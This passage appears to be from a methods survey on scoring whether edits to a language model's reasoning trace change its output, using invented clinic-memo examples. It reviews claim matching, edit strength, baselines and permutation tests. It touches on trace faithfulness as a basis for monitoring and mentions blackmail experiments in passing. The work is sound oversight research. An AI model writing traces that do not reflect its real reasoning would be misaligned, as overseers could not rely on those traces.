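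Similarity search is useful for narrowing the candidates but not for the final decision. When Hossain and Karmaker used an encoder to retrieve the closest sentence from the other text, it found the right counterpart for 63 percent of agreeing passages and 37 percent of conflicting ones. When they retrieved the five closest sentences, the right counterpart was among them for 92 percent of agreeing passages and 80 percent of conflicting ones.

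Relying on embedding similarity alone can hide a reversal, because encoders often place a statement close to its opposite. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) uses a low-compute method that treats each sentence as a claim and groups similar sentences by their embeddings. Some errors are tolerable when the method is used to choose training examples, as it is in that paper, but with memos it could put a claim and its reversal in the same group.

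*FactReview* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific papers, combines the two approaches. It uses similarity to retrieve candidate pairs of claims, then judges whether the claims in each pair express the same proposition under the same conditions. From the pairs that do, it chooses the largest possible set of one-to-one matches. An audit of 600 candidate pairs found a precision of 96.4 percent and a recall of 94.1 percent. Recall for the whole process may be lower, because the audit covered only pairs that the similarity search had retrieved.

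One-to-one matching prevents a long memo from scoring higher by repeating claims. *ActReview* (2026) uses it for this reason, and counts unmatched claims as over-generation or under-generation. But it handles partial matches badly. "Keep the clinic open through 2028" entails "Keep the clinic open", but the second claim doesn't entail the first. A matcher that accepts entailment in either direction would miss the loss of the date, and a strict matcher would treat the two claims as completely different. The prompt in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) has extra labels for claims that contain all of another claim's content and more, and specifies that missing information is not a contradiction.

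### When a harmless rewrite gets the higher score

Even perfect splitting and matching can produce a misleading D. Suppose a longer version of the clinic memo makes five claims:

- The council should keep the clinic open through 2028.
- It should fund the clinic from reserves.
- It should require quarterly staffing reviews.
- The clinic treats 9,000 patients a year.
- The nearest hospital is 40 minutes away.

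One memo in the table is a near copy of the original that reverses the recommendation to keep the clinic open and changes nothing else. A wordier rewrite keeps all five claims and adds three minor ones: the clinic opened in 1998, it has two floors, and the council last discussed it in March. Another memo drops the staffing reviews, and another adds a recommendation to close the pharmacy.

| New memo (all invented) | Shared | Missing | Added | D | Contradictions |
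| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near copy, one recommendation reversed | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 4/6 = 0.33 | 1 |
| Wordier rewrite, three minor facts added | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 − 5/8 = 0.375 | 0 |
| Staffing reviews dropped | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 4/5 = 0.20 | 0 |
| Pharmacy closure added | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 5/6 = 0.17 | 0 |

The harmless rewrite is the largest change of the four when measured by overlap, because D treats every claim equally and three facts about the building therefore outweigh the reversal of the memo's main recommendation. Counting contradictions puts the first two memos in the right order but misses the dropped requirement and the pharmacy closure. A researcher should therefore report missing, added and contradicted claims separately, and read the missing and added ones before deciding whether they matter.

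Splitting can make contradictions easier to detect. *CREDENCE* (2026), a fact-checking study, describes compound claims in which the evidence supports two parts and contradicts the third. A model that scores the whole claim may conclude that the evidence supports it, because the two supported parts drown out the third. Scoring each part separately exposes the contradiction, provided that the final verdict isn't a majority vote. (The paper describes its rule as a majority vote in one place and as "any refuted part refutes the claim" in another.)

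But checking many small claims also creates more chances for error. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) had six models judge whether one sentence entailed, contradicted or was neutral toward another, both as a whole and one atomic claim at a time. The models' verdicts on the claims were logically consistent with their verdict on the whole in 74 to 88 percent of cases. Deriving the overall verdict from the verdicts on the claims lowered every model's accuracy, by 2 to 9 percentage points.

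A false contradiction is more likely in a longer memo. If a model wrongly reports a contradiction for 1 percent of unchanged claims, and its errors are independent, about a third of unchanged 40-claim memos will have at least one false contradiction (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). A person can usually read all the reported contradictions, since there should be few. But this won't find the contradictions the model missed, and Hossain and Karmaker's results suggest there could be many.

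### Who decides which claims matter

An obvious response to the rewrite problem is to give important claims more weight, and Wanner and colleagues show why this is needed. They used GPT-4o to answer 6,733 questions, then had it falsify or remove the most important piece of information in each answer. Answers to the open-ended questions averaged about 29 claims, and falsifying the key information lowered their average FActScore only from 83.6 to 78.8. Removing it left the score at 83.6, because FActScore checks only the claims that are present.

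They then had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important, and scored only the vital ones. For questions with a single answer, such as which tribe Geronimo belonged to, falsifying the key information now lowered the score from 72.8 to 48.7. For open-ended questions, the score fell only from 82.7 to 75.4. The model had labeled about 11 of the 29 claims in those answers as vital, so one false claim still had little effect on the score. A policy memo is closer to the open-ended case, although the researcher can start with its recommendations.

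Weighting the claims can fix the ranking in the clinic example, but the result depends on the weight the researcher chooses and on how many minor facts the model adds. If each recommendation counts three times as much as each background fact, D is 0.43 for the reversed memo and 0.21 for the wordier rewrite. Any weight above about 1.2 puts them in this order, which is the right one. But if the rewrite adds ten minor facts instead of three, its D rises to 0.48, and a weight of three is no longer enough.

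Wanner and colleagues leave open where the weights come from, and other researchers have used different sources. In *CWF*, the model that splits a statement into claims also gives each claim a weight between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues use a separate model to score each claim's relevance to the user's question. *MAD-Fact* (2025) collects reference answers from several models and gives more weight to claims that appear in more of those answers.

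The frequency method suits encyclopedic questions, where models with knowledge of the subject will tend to mention the same central facts. In an intervention experiment, it could weight claims badly. If an edited trace leads the model to recommend closing the pharmacy, and hardly any other memo mentions the pharmacy, the most important new claim would get one of the lowest weights. If the extracting model sets the weights instead, it could weight the same claim differently in two memos if one of them mentions it only in passing.

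For a memo, it makes more sense to base the weights on what the reader has to decide. A council member could rank the kinds of claim before seeing any outputs, for example putting recommendations first, then conditions, then background. People will disagree about the exact weights, so it helps to check whether the result holds under a few reasonable alternatives. If it doesn't, the separate counts are more informative than any weighted total.

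### Summaries and medical advice

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) used atomic claims to test whether a model's explanation helps people predict its open-ended output for a new input. They changed the input, not the reasoning, but their scoring method would also work for edited traces.

GPT-4 Turbo summarized news articles or answered medical questions, and explained its approach either before the output (chain of thought) or after it (post hoc). It then split each explanation into atomic units and wrote new inputs to which the explanation should still apply. For example, an explanation might say that a summary should include the key event and a quotation. Student annotators checked whether each unit appeared in the new input and in the model's new output. They kept only the inputs that contained every unit.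 For these, if e is the set of units in the explanation and y′ is the new output,

precision = (number of units in e that appear in y′) / (number of units in e)

For medical explanations, GPT-4 Turbo also sorted the units into patient details, such as symptoms, and suggestions. The annotators then looked for the patient details in the question and the suggestions in the answer.

| Measure | News summaries | Medical advice |
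| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision, chain of thought | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, post hoc explanation | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Explanations split correctly | 96% | 57% |
| Agreement between two people (Cohen's kappa) | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between a person and GPT-4 Turbo | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. By this measure, GPT-4 Turbo was about as good as a person at checking whether a unit appears in a text, at least for summaries. Splitting medical explanations into units was less reliable, with 13 of 30 splits faulty. Most of the faulty splits left out a detail, and others put a unit in the wrong category, such as listing a possible cause as a symptom.

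Limpijankit and colleagues have some evidence that the bad splits don't explain the low precision for medical advice. When they gave the model its original explanation and had it follow that explanation in the new output, precision was 1.00. They conclude that the model often didn't follow its explanation. That isn't always a fault, since a new detail can justify new advice. In one of their examples, a person with chest pain during exercise mentions a new caffeine supplement, and the sensible advice changes from warming up properly to stopping the supplement.

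To apply the method to an edited trace, a researcher would extract the claims that the edit introduced and look for them in the new memo. This would show whether the memo followed the edit, while D shows only that the memo changed. Some of those claims might have appeared anyway, so the researcher would also need to look for them in memos produced without the edit. The splitting errors may recur here, because separating a memo's recommendations from its background is much like separating medical suggestions from symptoms.

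### Plans: actions, order and dependencies

A list of claims is an incomplete description of a plan. "Hold a hearing, then vote" and "Vote, then hold a hearing" contain the same two actions, but in the second plan the hearing can't influence the vote.

Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI in which programs search for sequences of actions that reach a goal, have long had measures for this. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) credits Srivastava and colleagues with proposing three of them in 2007:

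- Action distance compares the sets of actions in the two plans.
- Causal-link distance compares dependencies. A causal link connects an action that produces some condition to a later action that needs it.
- State distance compares the situations that the plans pass through after each step.

Action distance and causal-link distance use the same Jaccard formula as claim overlap. In an example from *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011), two plans have three actions each and share two, so their action distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The action that differs also changes some of the causal links, so the plans share three of seven links and their causal-link distance is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57.

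The next example is a plan for deciding the clinic's future: hire an auditor, book a hall, hold a public hearing on the audit, and vote. It has three causal links. The hearing depends on the auditor's report and the hall, and the vote depends on the public's comments from the hearing. Order distance here is the share of the six pairs of actions that have switched order.

| New plan (all invented) | Action distance | Order distance | Causal-link distance |
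| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book the hall before hiring the auditor | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0 |
| Vote before the hearing | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

Action distance detects neither change, and order distance does not distinguish between them. Only causal-link distance separates the harmless swap from the one that makes the hearing pointless. A change of order is therefore substantive if a later step needed the result of an earlier one, and stylistic if not.

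State distance is less suitable for memos. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) defines it as a step-by-step comparison of two plans that assigns the maximum difference to any steps left over in the longer plan. If the new plan adds a trivial step at the start, such as telling the staff, every later comparison is off by one. *Bridging the Gap* also describes a uniqueness measure, which treats two plans as unrelated if either has an action that the other lacks, so the extra message to the staff would make an otherwise identical plan count as unrelated.

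These measures were all designed for plans in a formal language, where each action has a fixed name and a list of the conditions it requires and produces. In a prose plan, someone first has to establish that "public hearing" and "town meeting" are the same action, which is the claim-matching problem again. Dependencies between actions are even harder to identify, because writers often leave them unstated. A plan may never say that the vote should take the hearing into account, so the model that extracts the links would have to infer it.

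Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation, Robust Noise Reduction*, take a looser approach that works on prose. They train customer-service models for a cloud computing company, and use a language-model judge to compare each model's plan with one based on a real support conversation. For an intervention experiment, the plan from before the edit would take the place of the real one. The judge compares three things:

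- the current decision, which is whether to reply to the customer or call a software tool
- the details of that action, such as the main points of the reply or the tool's name and key settings
- the subsequent plan, meaning what the agent intends to do after seeing the result

The judge labels each of these, and the plan as a whole, as consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent. Two plans that start differently but reach the same solution should usually count as partially consistent. This makes sense for customer service, where several approaches may solve the same problem.

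The rules for the overall label don't properly cover plans that diverge after the first decision, which matters for edited traces. The judge may call two plans inconsistent only if their first decisions differ fundamentally and lead to significantly different solutions. Suppose both plans begin by asking the customer for an error log, but one then repairs the server and the other deletes it. The judge can't call them inconsistent because the first decision is the same, but "partially consistent" is meant for slight differences that don't affect the solution. Ma and colleagues report 91.5 percent agreement with human experts for a related judge that compares replies, but they give no figure for the plan rubric. A researcher who borrows the rubric should allow a reversal at any step to make the plans inconsistent, and test the judge on plans that diverge late.

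## Which differences count as substantive

People who edit traces disagree about which changes matter, and a researcher has to decide this before choosing a label, a list of claims or a judge's prompt. On the broad view, any detectable change in the output counts. If an edit leads a model to write a colder letter, the trace affected the letter, even if the letter still asks for the same thing. The score in *LIFT* fits this view because it registers any drop in the probability of the original answer. On the narrow view, only changed decisions and assertions count, because people act on those. Han and colleagues use an even narrower standard and compare only stances.

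The broad view, which counts differences in style, makes most sense for writing tasks, where part of the reasoning is about style. *R2-Write* (2026) sorts the revisions a model makes while reasoning about a piece of writing into categories that include correcting facts or logic and improving the writing without fixing an error. If a trace plans to open a letter with a patient's story and the letter does, the trace was faithful about the opening, and a score that ignores style would miss this.

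The broad view is too permissive because almost every trace passes. A language model computes each word from the text before it, so editing the trace usually shifts the probabilities of later words at least slightly, even if the trace doesn't affect the decision.

A broad score is more informative when it finds no difference. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) edited the written plans that image generators work from, keeping the random seeds fixed. Cutting a plan at the point where the text encoder stops processing text left 272 of 286 images byte-for-byte identical. The missing text had no effect on those 272 images, however one defines a substantive difference.

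### Five hard cases

A useful test for a disputed change is whether someone acting on the text would do anything differently.

**"Must" becomes "should".** In a contract, "must" creates a duty and "should" usually doesn't, so the change is substantive. It also matters in clinical instructions like Frias's, where embedding distance did badly on this change. The case is less clear in a memo to a city council, because the council can reject the advice either way. But if the memo makes ten recommendations and the budget covers six, the wording could affect which six the council funds.

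**A caveat disappears.** "Closing the clinic would save $2 million a year if the state keeps its grant" becomes a stronger claim without its condition, so even the narrow view should count the deletion as substantive. Deleting "all forecasts are uncertain" changes almost nothing. Omitting a separate fact, such as the distance to the nearest hospital, is harder to classify because the memo's other claims stay the same but the council loses a reason to keep the clinic.

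**The arguments change order.** *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of when word order matters. "Is Nicole related to Heather?" means the same with the names swapped, but "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" doesn't. Similarly, two independent arguments for the clinic support it equally in either order, but reordering a list headed "in order of priority" changes its meaning. Moving the cost argument from the first page of the memo to the last is somewhere in between, because the claims stay the same but a busy reader may not get to that argument.

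**The verdict stays the same but the reason changes.** Suppose the memo still recommends keeping the clinic open, but now because of travel times instead of infection rates. A council voting this week would probably vote the same way. But if infection rates fell next year, only the new memo's argument would still hold. A stance score would show no change, which is correct if the question is whether the trace determined the recommendation, but wrong if the question is whether the memo's stated reasons came from the trace.

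A change in tone is substantive when tone matters to the text's purpose. If a fundraising letter turns from warm to dry, readers may give less, even if its facts and request stay the same. The same change in a maintenance report would be trivial.

Neither view handles all five cases well, because the broad view counts harmless reordering as substantive and the narrow view misses the letter case. The right choice depends partly on the task and partly on why someone is reading the trace. A safety team that reads traces to catch an agent planning something harmful mostly needs to know whether the traces determine the agent's actions. An editor who wants to know why a model's essays sound bitter needs a score that includes tone.

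### Did the output change in the way the edit implies?

Researchers also disagree about whether a change has to follow the content of the edit to count. An undirected score counts any change in the answer, and Jia and colleagues define necessity this way. A directed score counts only changes that the edit implies. Nwadike and colleagues lean toward directed scoring when they write that changing a relevant step should "predictably affect" the output. Hao and colleagues check whether Einstein disappears from a list, which is also directed because the inserted thought is to leave him out.

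Ribeiro and colleagues drew this distinction before reasoning traces were in use, in tests that edited the inputs to language software. They separated invariance tests, where the output should stay the same, from directional expectation tests, where it should change in a particular way or at least not move the wrong way. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8 percent of the time when the edit changed place names in tweets about airlines, which shouldn't affect how positive a tweet seems. It failed 34.6 percent of the time when the edit added a phrase such as "You are lame," which shouldn't make a tweet seem more positive.

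Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) applied directed scoring to reasoning steps in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* Their models followed chains of two to six made-up facts, so changing one step implied exactly one new answer. They recorded whether the model gave that answer, kept the original or gave a different one. When they edited the text of a step, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 88.2 percent of cases. They also tried activation patching, which leaves the text alone and replaces the model's internal values at that step with values from a run where the step was different. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9 percent of cases.

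Depending on the setting, up to 19 percent of the patches changed the answer to something else. An undirected score would count these changes as evidence that the model used the step, but the patch may have just disrupted the computation. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the stated steps matter. That conclusion is less certain, because an edited step appears in the model's context and a patch doesn't, so the two interventions may not be equivalent.

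Directed scores can miss real changes too. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested agents that had to move unlocked files. It announced to the agent that a file's lock had switched, but didn't edit the agent's trace. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the agent moves the file less often after it locks, or more often after it unlocks. With its earlier notes in the prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 without fresh reasoning and 0.33 with it. But a score of 0 doesn't mean that the agent's commands stayed the same, since changes in the right and wrong directions cancel out. The score also records only whether the agent moved the file, so it misses other sensible responses to the announcement, such as checking the file instead of acting, which Qwen3.5-9B did in 36 of 75 cases.

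### When the output fails to follow

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov et al., 2026) uses tasks in which every edit implies one correct output. The model first fills in a structure, such as a grading rubric or a fact-checking checklist, and a fixed rule turns that structure into a decision, so an edited rubric has only one correct grade. Models seemed consistent with the structures they had written themselves, but they failed to update their decisions after an edit in up to 60 percent of cases.

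The models often seem to have failed because they had trouble applying the rule, not because they ignored the structures. When a model only had to pass the structure to a program that applied the rule, most of the failures disappeared. In fact-checking, the gap between consistency with the model's own checklist and consistency after an edit fell from as much as 0.63 to 0.03 or less. In a coding task, however, the more capable models seem to have bypassed the written steps and worked out the answer from the code.

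Telling the models to treat the edited structure as the ultimate truth didn't reliably help. For Qwen-3 8B, the share of cases with a consistent decision both before and after the edit rose from 0.52 to 0.63 in rubric grading but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 in fact-checking.

Xu and colleagues used a control that would also work for memos. When they edited individual fields of a plan, the image generators reliably carried out only color changes. They found the same limit when they put the same sentences in the user's prompt, so the problem was the generator, not the plan. If a model ignores a new budget figure in its trace, a researcher can put the figure in the prompt. If the model ignores it there too, its failure to follow the edited trace is weak evidence about whether it uses its trace.

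### A partial target for an essay

An edit to a trace never implies a single essay the way an edited rubric implies a single grade. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) makes the same point about summaries. Many different summaries would fit an explanation that names are important. Limpijankit and colleagues therefore use the explanation to narrow down the possible outputs rather than to predict the exact one.

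The same idea works for an edited trace. Let H be the set of memos that fit the edit. A directed score then requires

y′ ∈ H and y ∉ H

so the new memo has to fit the edit and the original must not. The second condition does the same job as Han and colleagues' contrast condition.

Nobody can list every memo in H, but a researcher can write down what its members should have in common. Suppose the trace for the clinic memo says that reserves can cover the clinic through 2028, and the edit says that they will run out in 2026. Before generating anything, the researcher writes down three expectations:

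- The memo no longer relies on reserves through 2028.
- It names another source of money or an earlier closing date.
- It still requires quarterly staffing reviews.

| New memo (all invented) | Did any decision change? | Did it change as expected? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A property tax pays for the clinic from 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| The clinic closes in 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Reserves still pay through 2028, but the staffing reviews are gone | Yes | No |
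| A property tax pays from 2026, and the staffing reviews are gone | Yes | Partly |
| No change | No | No |

An undirected score treats the first four memos alike. The third is the most suspicious because the edit gave the model no reason to drop the reviews, so their absence may reflect ordinary variation between outputs.

Software testers have long used written expectations when nobody knows the correct output. In this method, called metamorphic testing, the tester specifies how two outputs should relate, and a violation counts as a failure. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the method to a 1998 proposal by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu, and *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applies it to language models. Writing the expectations first is important for memos because almost any change can seem like a consequence of the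 edit to someone who already knows what changed.

The expectations could still be wrong. Another part of the trace might mention a state grant that would cover the shortfall, which could make it reasonable to keep the clinic open without new funding. Two people could write expectations separately and use only the ones they agree on. The researcher should also report an undirected score, since an edit can have real effects that nobody predicted.

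*Do Models Explain Themselves?* suggests that future work could show someone the real output among fakes and ask which one fits the explanation. A researcher could adapt this by showing a person the edit, along with the two memos in random order, and asking which memo came after the edit. Guessing would be right half the time. Judging whether the memos are equivalent has to be a separate task, because the edit must be hidden for that judgment. A correct choice wouldn't prove that the advice changed, because the new memo might just repeat a phrase from the edit.

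### When a change of style in the trace matters

Von Recum and colleagues found that a stylistic edit to a trace can have more than stylistic effects. In one of their seven edits, another model paraphrased the trace up to a chosen point. In unedited traces, about 15 percent of sentences expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". After a paraphrase, only about 8 percent of the next 20 sentences did, so the models seem to have continued in the more confident style.

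Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, though the models usually still reached the right answer. It shortened the traces of seven of the nine models but more than tripled the length of the other two models' traces. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing barely affected accuracy, but they tested an older assistant model that was not trained to write long, self-correcting traces.

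The lost expressions of doubt may explain part of the drop. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after a paraphrase early in the trace raised the share of problems that models solved in most attempts by about 3 percentage points, but the gain was only 0.2 points when the paraphrase came late. Some of the drop could also come from the amount of text replaced, because the paraphrase rewrote everything up to the chosen point, while the other edits changed only one step.

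Von Recum and colleagues treat expressions of doubt as style, and their manual check of 100 paraphrases supports the claim that the content survived. But "let me check" suggests that the previous step might be wrong, as a caveat in a memo suggests that a forecast might be. Someone who counts a dropped caveat as substantive should arguably count the removal of these phrases as substantive too. Either way, a researcher can't assume that a memo written from a paraphrased trace will give the same advice. If the paraphrase removes expressions of doubt about the state grant, the memo may lose its caveat too.

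### Edits of unequal strength

A low divergence score may also mean that the edit gave the model little reason to change its output. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) rates edits from 0 to 3. An edit rated 0 preserves the meaning or doesn't interfere with the reasoning, and one rated 1 might interfere slightly. An edit rated 2 notably weakens, removes or reverses the support for an answer, and one rated 3 clearly shifts support to another answer on the list.

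An edit can change the meaning of the reasoning a lot and still be weak in this sense. For example, calling bacon a vegetable is a weak edit if the answer doesn't depend on what bacon is. In a set of 96 edited traces, cosine distance had a correlation of −0.06 with a human annotator's strength ratings, while a language-model judge that saw the question and the original reasoning had a correlation of 0.89.

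Le and colleagues then used the judge to rate an existing collection of traces in which another model had added a mistake to one step. More than half of the edits were weak (strength 0 or 1). For most of the models that wrote the traces, fewer than 10 percent of the edits were strong. Earlier researchers had expected these edits to change the answers, so some of the "unfaithful" results probably came from edits that shouldn't have changed the answer.

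The share of strong edits in each study can distort comparisons between studies. Suppose a model changes its recommendation after 40 percent of strong edits and 5 percent of weak ones. Its overall rate would be 8.5 percent in a study where 10 percent of the edits are strong, and 26 percent in a study where 60 percent are strong. The model would seem about three times as responsive in the second study, even though it responds to each kind of edit at the same rate in both.

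Le and colleagues therefore report the share of changed answers separately for each strength. Even then, the type of edit matters. On a set of science questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its answer after 29 percent of strong edits to the trace and 84 percent of strong edits to the question. To summarize each model, they subtract the rate at strength 0 from the rate at strength 3. The results for questions about sports show how the type of edit can reverse a ranking:

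| Model | Edits to the trace | Edits to the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 96.0 points | 12.6 points |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 47.2 points | 60.9 points |

The smaller model seems more responsive than the larger one to edits to the trace, but less responsive to edits to the question. The exact figures for traces are uncertain because there were few strong edits. Le and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may have memorized some of the questions, and they recommend comparing models only on the same type of edit.

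This scale needs some adaptation for memos because level 3 depends on a list of possible answers. A researcher could base the levels on the written expectations instead. An edit that should reverse the main recommendation would rank above one that should only change a date, and an edit with no expected consequences would get a 0. A scale like this would also have made the violation rates in *Project Ariadne* easier to interpret. Someone other than the person scoring the memos should rate the edits before seeing any outputs. Otherwise, the rater could easily decide that an edit was weak because the memo didn't change.

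## How much outputs differ when nothing was edited

A model that writes two memos from the same prompt may recommend keeping the clinic open in one and closing it in the other, even when nobody edited anything. A raw divergence score is therefore hard to interpret until the researcher compares it with the divergence in a control condition. Researchers who agree on what counts as a substantive change can still disagree about how much change is evidence that the edit had an effect, and they differ over which control to use.

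### Three baselines

| Baseline | What the researcher does | What it accounts for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rerun | Runs the unedited prompt again, which gives a new trace and a new memo | Random variation between runs |
| Regeneration | Keeps the full unedited trace and has the model write the memo again | The effect of writing the memo a second time |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the trace without changing its meaning, then has the model continue | Sensitivity to any new wording |

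Reruns are the easiest to collect, but they don't quite match most experiments, which usually edit one stored trace, because each rerun has its own trace. If the stored trace happened to lean toward closing the clinic, memos written from it would differ from the reruns even without an edit. Memos written from one fixed trace may also vary much less than reruns do, so the reruns' larger variation could hide a real effect of the edit.

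Regeneration avoids both problems because the trace stays the same. If the edit is in the middle of the trace and the model writes the remaining steps itself, the control should regenerate from the same point with the original sentence in place. *Thought Branches* uses this control for each sentence it tests. Khanzadeh's audit has no baseline, so a reader can't tell how much of a score is ordinary variation.

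### Writing the answer again

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, used regeneration to find out how much of a trace a model needs to write working code. They collected traces from four open-weight reasoning models on 866 Python tasks, which included writing new functions and fixing real bugs. They cut the traces short and had Qwen3-32B write a program from what remained, with its reasoning mode off so that it wouldn't replace the missing steps.

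This procedure both shortens the trace and has the program written again, often by a different model. Huang and colleagues therefore also had Qwen3-32B write programs from the full traces, and used those as the baseline for the shortened traces. The table gives the share of tasks solved in three of their twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

| Model that wrote the trace, and task | Original answer | Rewritten from full trace | Rewritten from first half |
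| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B, new functions (HumanEval Pro) | 79.3% | 79.3% | 76.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, new functions (HumanEval Pro) | 78.7% | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, bug fixing | 5.8% | 6.8% | 5.7% |

In the last row, the apparent drop from losing half the trace depends on the baseline. It is 0.1 percentage points against the original answers and 1.1 points against the rewritten ones. One point is only about three of the 328 bugs, so neither figure is reliable. None of the half-length traces did significantly worse than the full ones.

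Rewriting alone changed accuracy only slightly here, by at most 0.6 points on new functions and 1.0 on bug fixing. It would probably matter more for memos. Two programs can differ in every line and both pass the tests, so accuracy does not measure most of the variation that rewriting causes. An embedding distance or a list of claims would detect much more of it.

### From 70 percent to 40 percent

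Suppose that 70 percent of memos from unedited runs recommend keeping the clinic, and that an edit to the trace lowers this to 40 percent. Let p = 0.7 and q = 0.4. If D is 1 when two memos disagree and 0 when they agree, its average is:

- 2p(1 − p) = 0.42 for two unedited memos
- 2q(1 − q) = 0.48 for two edited memos
- p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = 0.54 for one of each

A researcher who reported only the 0.54 would greatly exaggerate the effect, since memos from the same condition disagree 45 percent of the time on average. Subtracting that average gives

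p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

which here is 0.54 − 0.45 = 0.09, or 0.3 squared. The result is 0 only if the edit leaves the share unchanged. With more than two labels, it becomes half the sum of the squared differences between the shares.

Subtracting only the disagreement among unedited memos from the disagreement in mixed pairs can hide an effect completely. The difference is (p − q)(2p − 1), which is 0 whenever p is 0.5. If unedited memos split evenly, half of the mixed pairs will disagree, whether the edit makes every memo recommend keeping the clinic or makes every memo recommend closing it. The difference can also be negative. If an edit raises the share from 60 to 90 percent, mixed pairs disagree 42 percent of the time and unedited pairs 48 percent.

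When the memos have labels, reporting the two shares is simpler. A fall of 30 points is easier to understand than a score of 0.09, and squaring makes small effects look negligible, since a fall of 10 points scores only 0.01. The subtraction is more useful when the researcher has only pairwise scores, such as a judge's verdicts on whether two memos are equivalent.

One pair of memos is weak evidence of whether the edit mattered. An edited and an unedited memo disagree 54 percent of the time if the edit has the effect above, and 42 percent of the time if it has no effect. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, one disagreement raises the probability of an effect from 50 to only 56 percent.

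### How many memos are enough

Suppose the researcher writes 20 memos in each condition, and 14 unedited memos and 8 edited ones recommend keeping the clinic. These are the same 70 and 40 percent. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a split this uneven. Altogether 22 of the 40 memos say "keep". If the edit had no effect, any division of the 40 memos into two groups of 20 would be equally likely, and the number of "keep" memos in the unedited group would be x with probability

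C(20, x) · C(20, 22 − x) / C(40, 22)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up the probabilities for 14 or more, and for 8 or fewer, gives a p-value of about 0.11. By the usual cutoff of 0.05, a 30-point difference between two groups of 20 isn't significant. With 28 of 40 against 16 of 40, the shares are the same but the p-value is about 0.013.

The researcher can estimate before starting how many memos the experiment needs. It needs roughly 50 memos per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 40 percent, and roughly 375 for a fall from 70 to 60 percent. A p-value of 0.11 from 20 memos is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored its trace.

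Fewer samples are enough when the baseline is more predictable, as with the near-constant item in Hao and colleagues' lists. If that item appeared in 10 of 10 unedited lists and 3 of 10 edited ones, the p-value would be about 0.003. The researchers generated 45,000 lists in all, enough to estimate the effect separately for each question and model.

A hundred memos from one edited trace can establish that the edit changed what the model wrote in that case, but they can't show whether the effect holds for other traces, which might rely on the reserves figure much less. *Thought Branches* argues that a single trace is inadequate for understanding what caused an answer. Its blackmail experiments used 20 starting traces for each of four models.

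### Testing outputs that have no labels

Fisher's test needs a label for each memo. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test that needs only a similarity score for each pair of outputs. They call it distribution-based perturbation analysis. They change the prompt or the model, but the same steps work for an edited trace:

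1. Sample k outputs without the edit and k with it.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of unedited outputs, and of every pair with one output from each condition.
3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are. This is the test statistic.
4. Pool all 2k outputs, divide them at random into two new groups of k, and compute the statistic again. Repeat this B times.

The p-value for this permutation test is (1 + the number of random divisions with a statistic at least as large as that of the real division) / (1 + B), where B is the total number of random divisions. Fisher's test works the same way but counts every possible division instead of a random sample.

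Shuffling the outputs rather than the similarity scores is important because the scores aren't independent. Twenty outputs in each condition form 190 unedited pairs and 400 mixed pairs, and one odd memo affects the score of every pair it belongs to. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method that treated the similarity scores as interchangeable. The 2025 paper explains why this assumption can fail.

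In one of the 2025 experiments, the researchers asked models a medical question, preceded by an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the four medical roles changed the answers significantly, while the four other roles did in five of eight cases. GPT-4's raw statistic for the medical roles was still 0.20 to 0.25, compared with 0.32 for the comedian. A score well above 0 can therefore be ordinary, and the only way to tell is to compare it with scores from shuffled outputs.

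The test can only detect differences that affect the similarity scores, and Rauba and colleagues caution that a non-significant result doesn't mean the two sets of outputs have the same distribution. They mostly use the cosine similarity of embeddings, so with memos the test would share the weaknesses of embedding distance. A researcher can keep the test and replace cosine similarity with a judge's verdict or the overlap between two lists of claims. The p-value then applies to whatever the new score measures.

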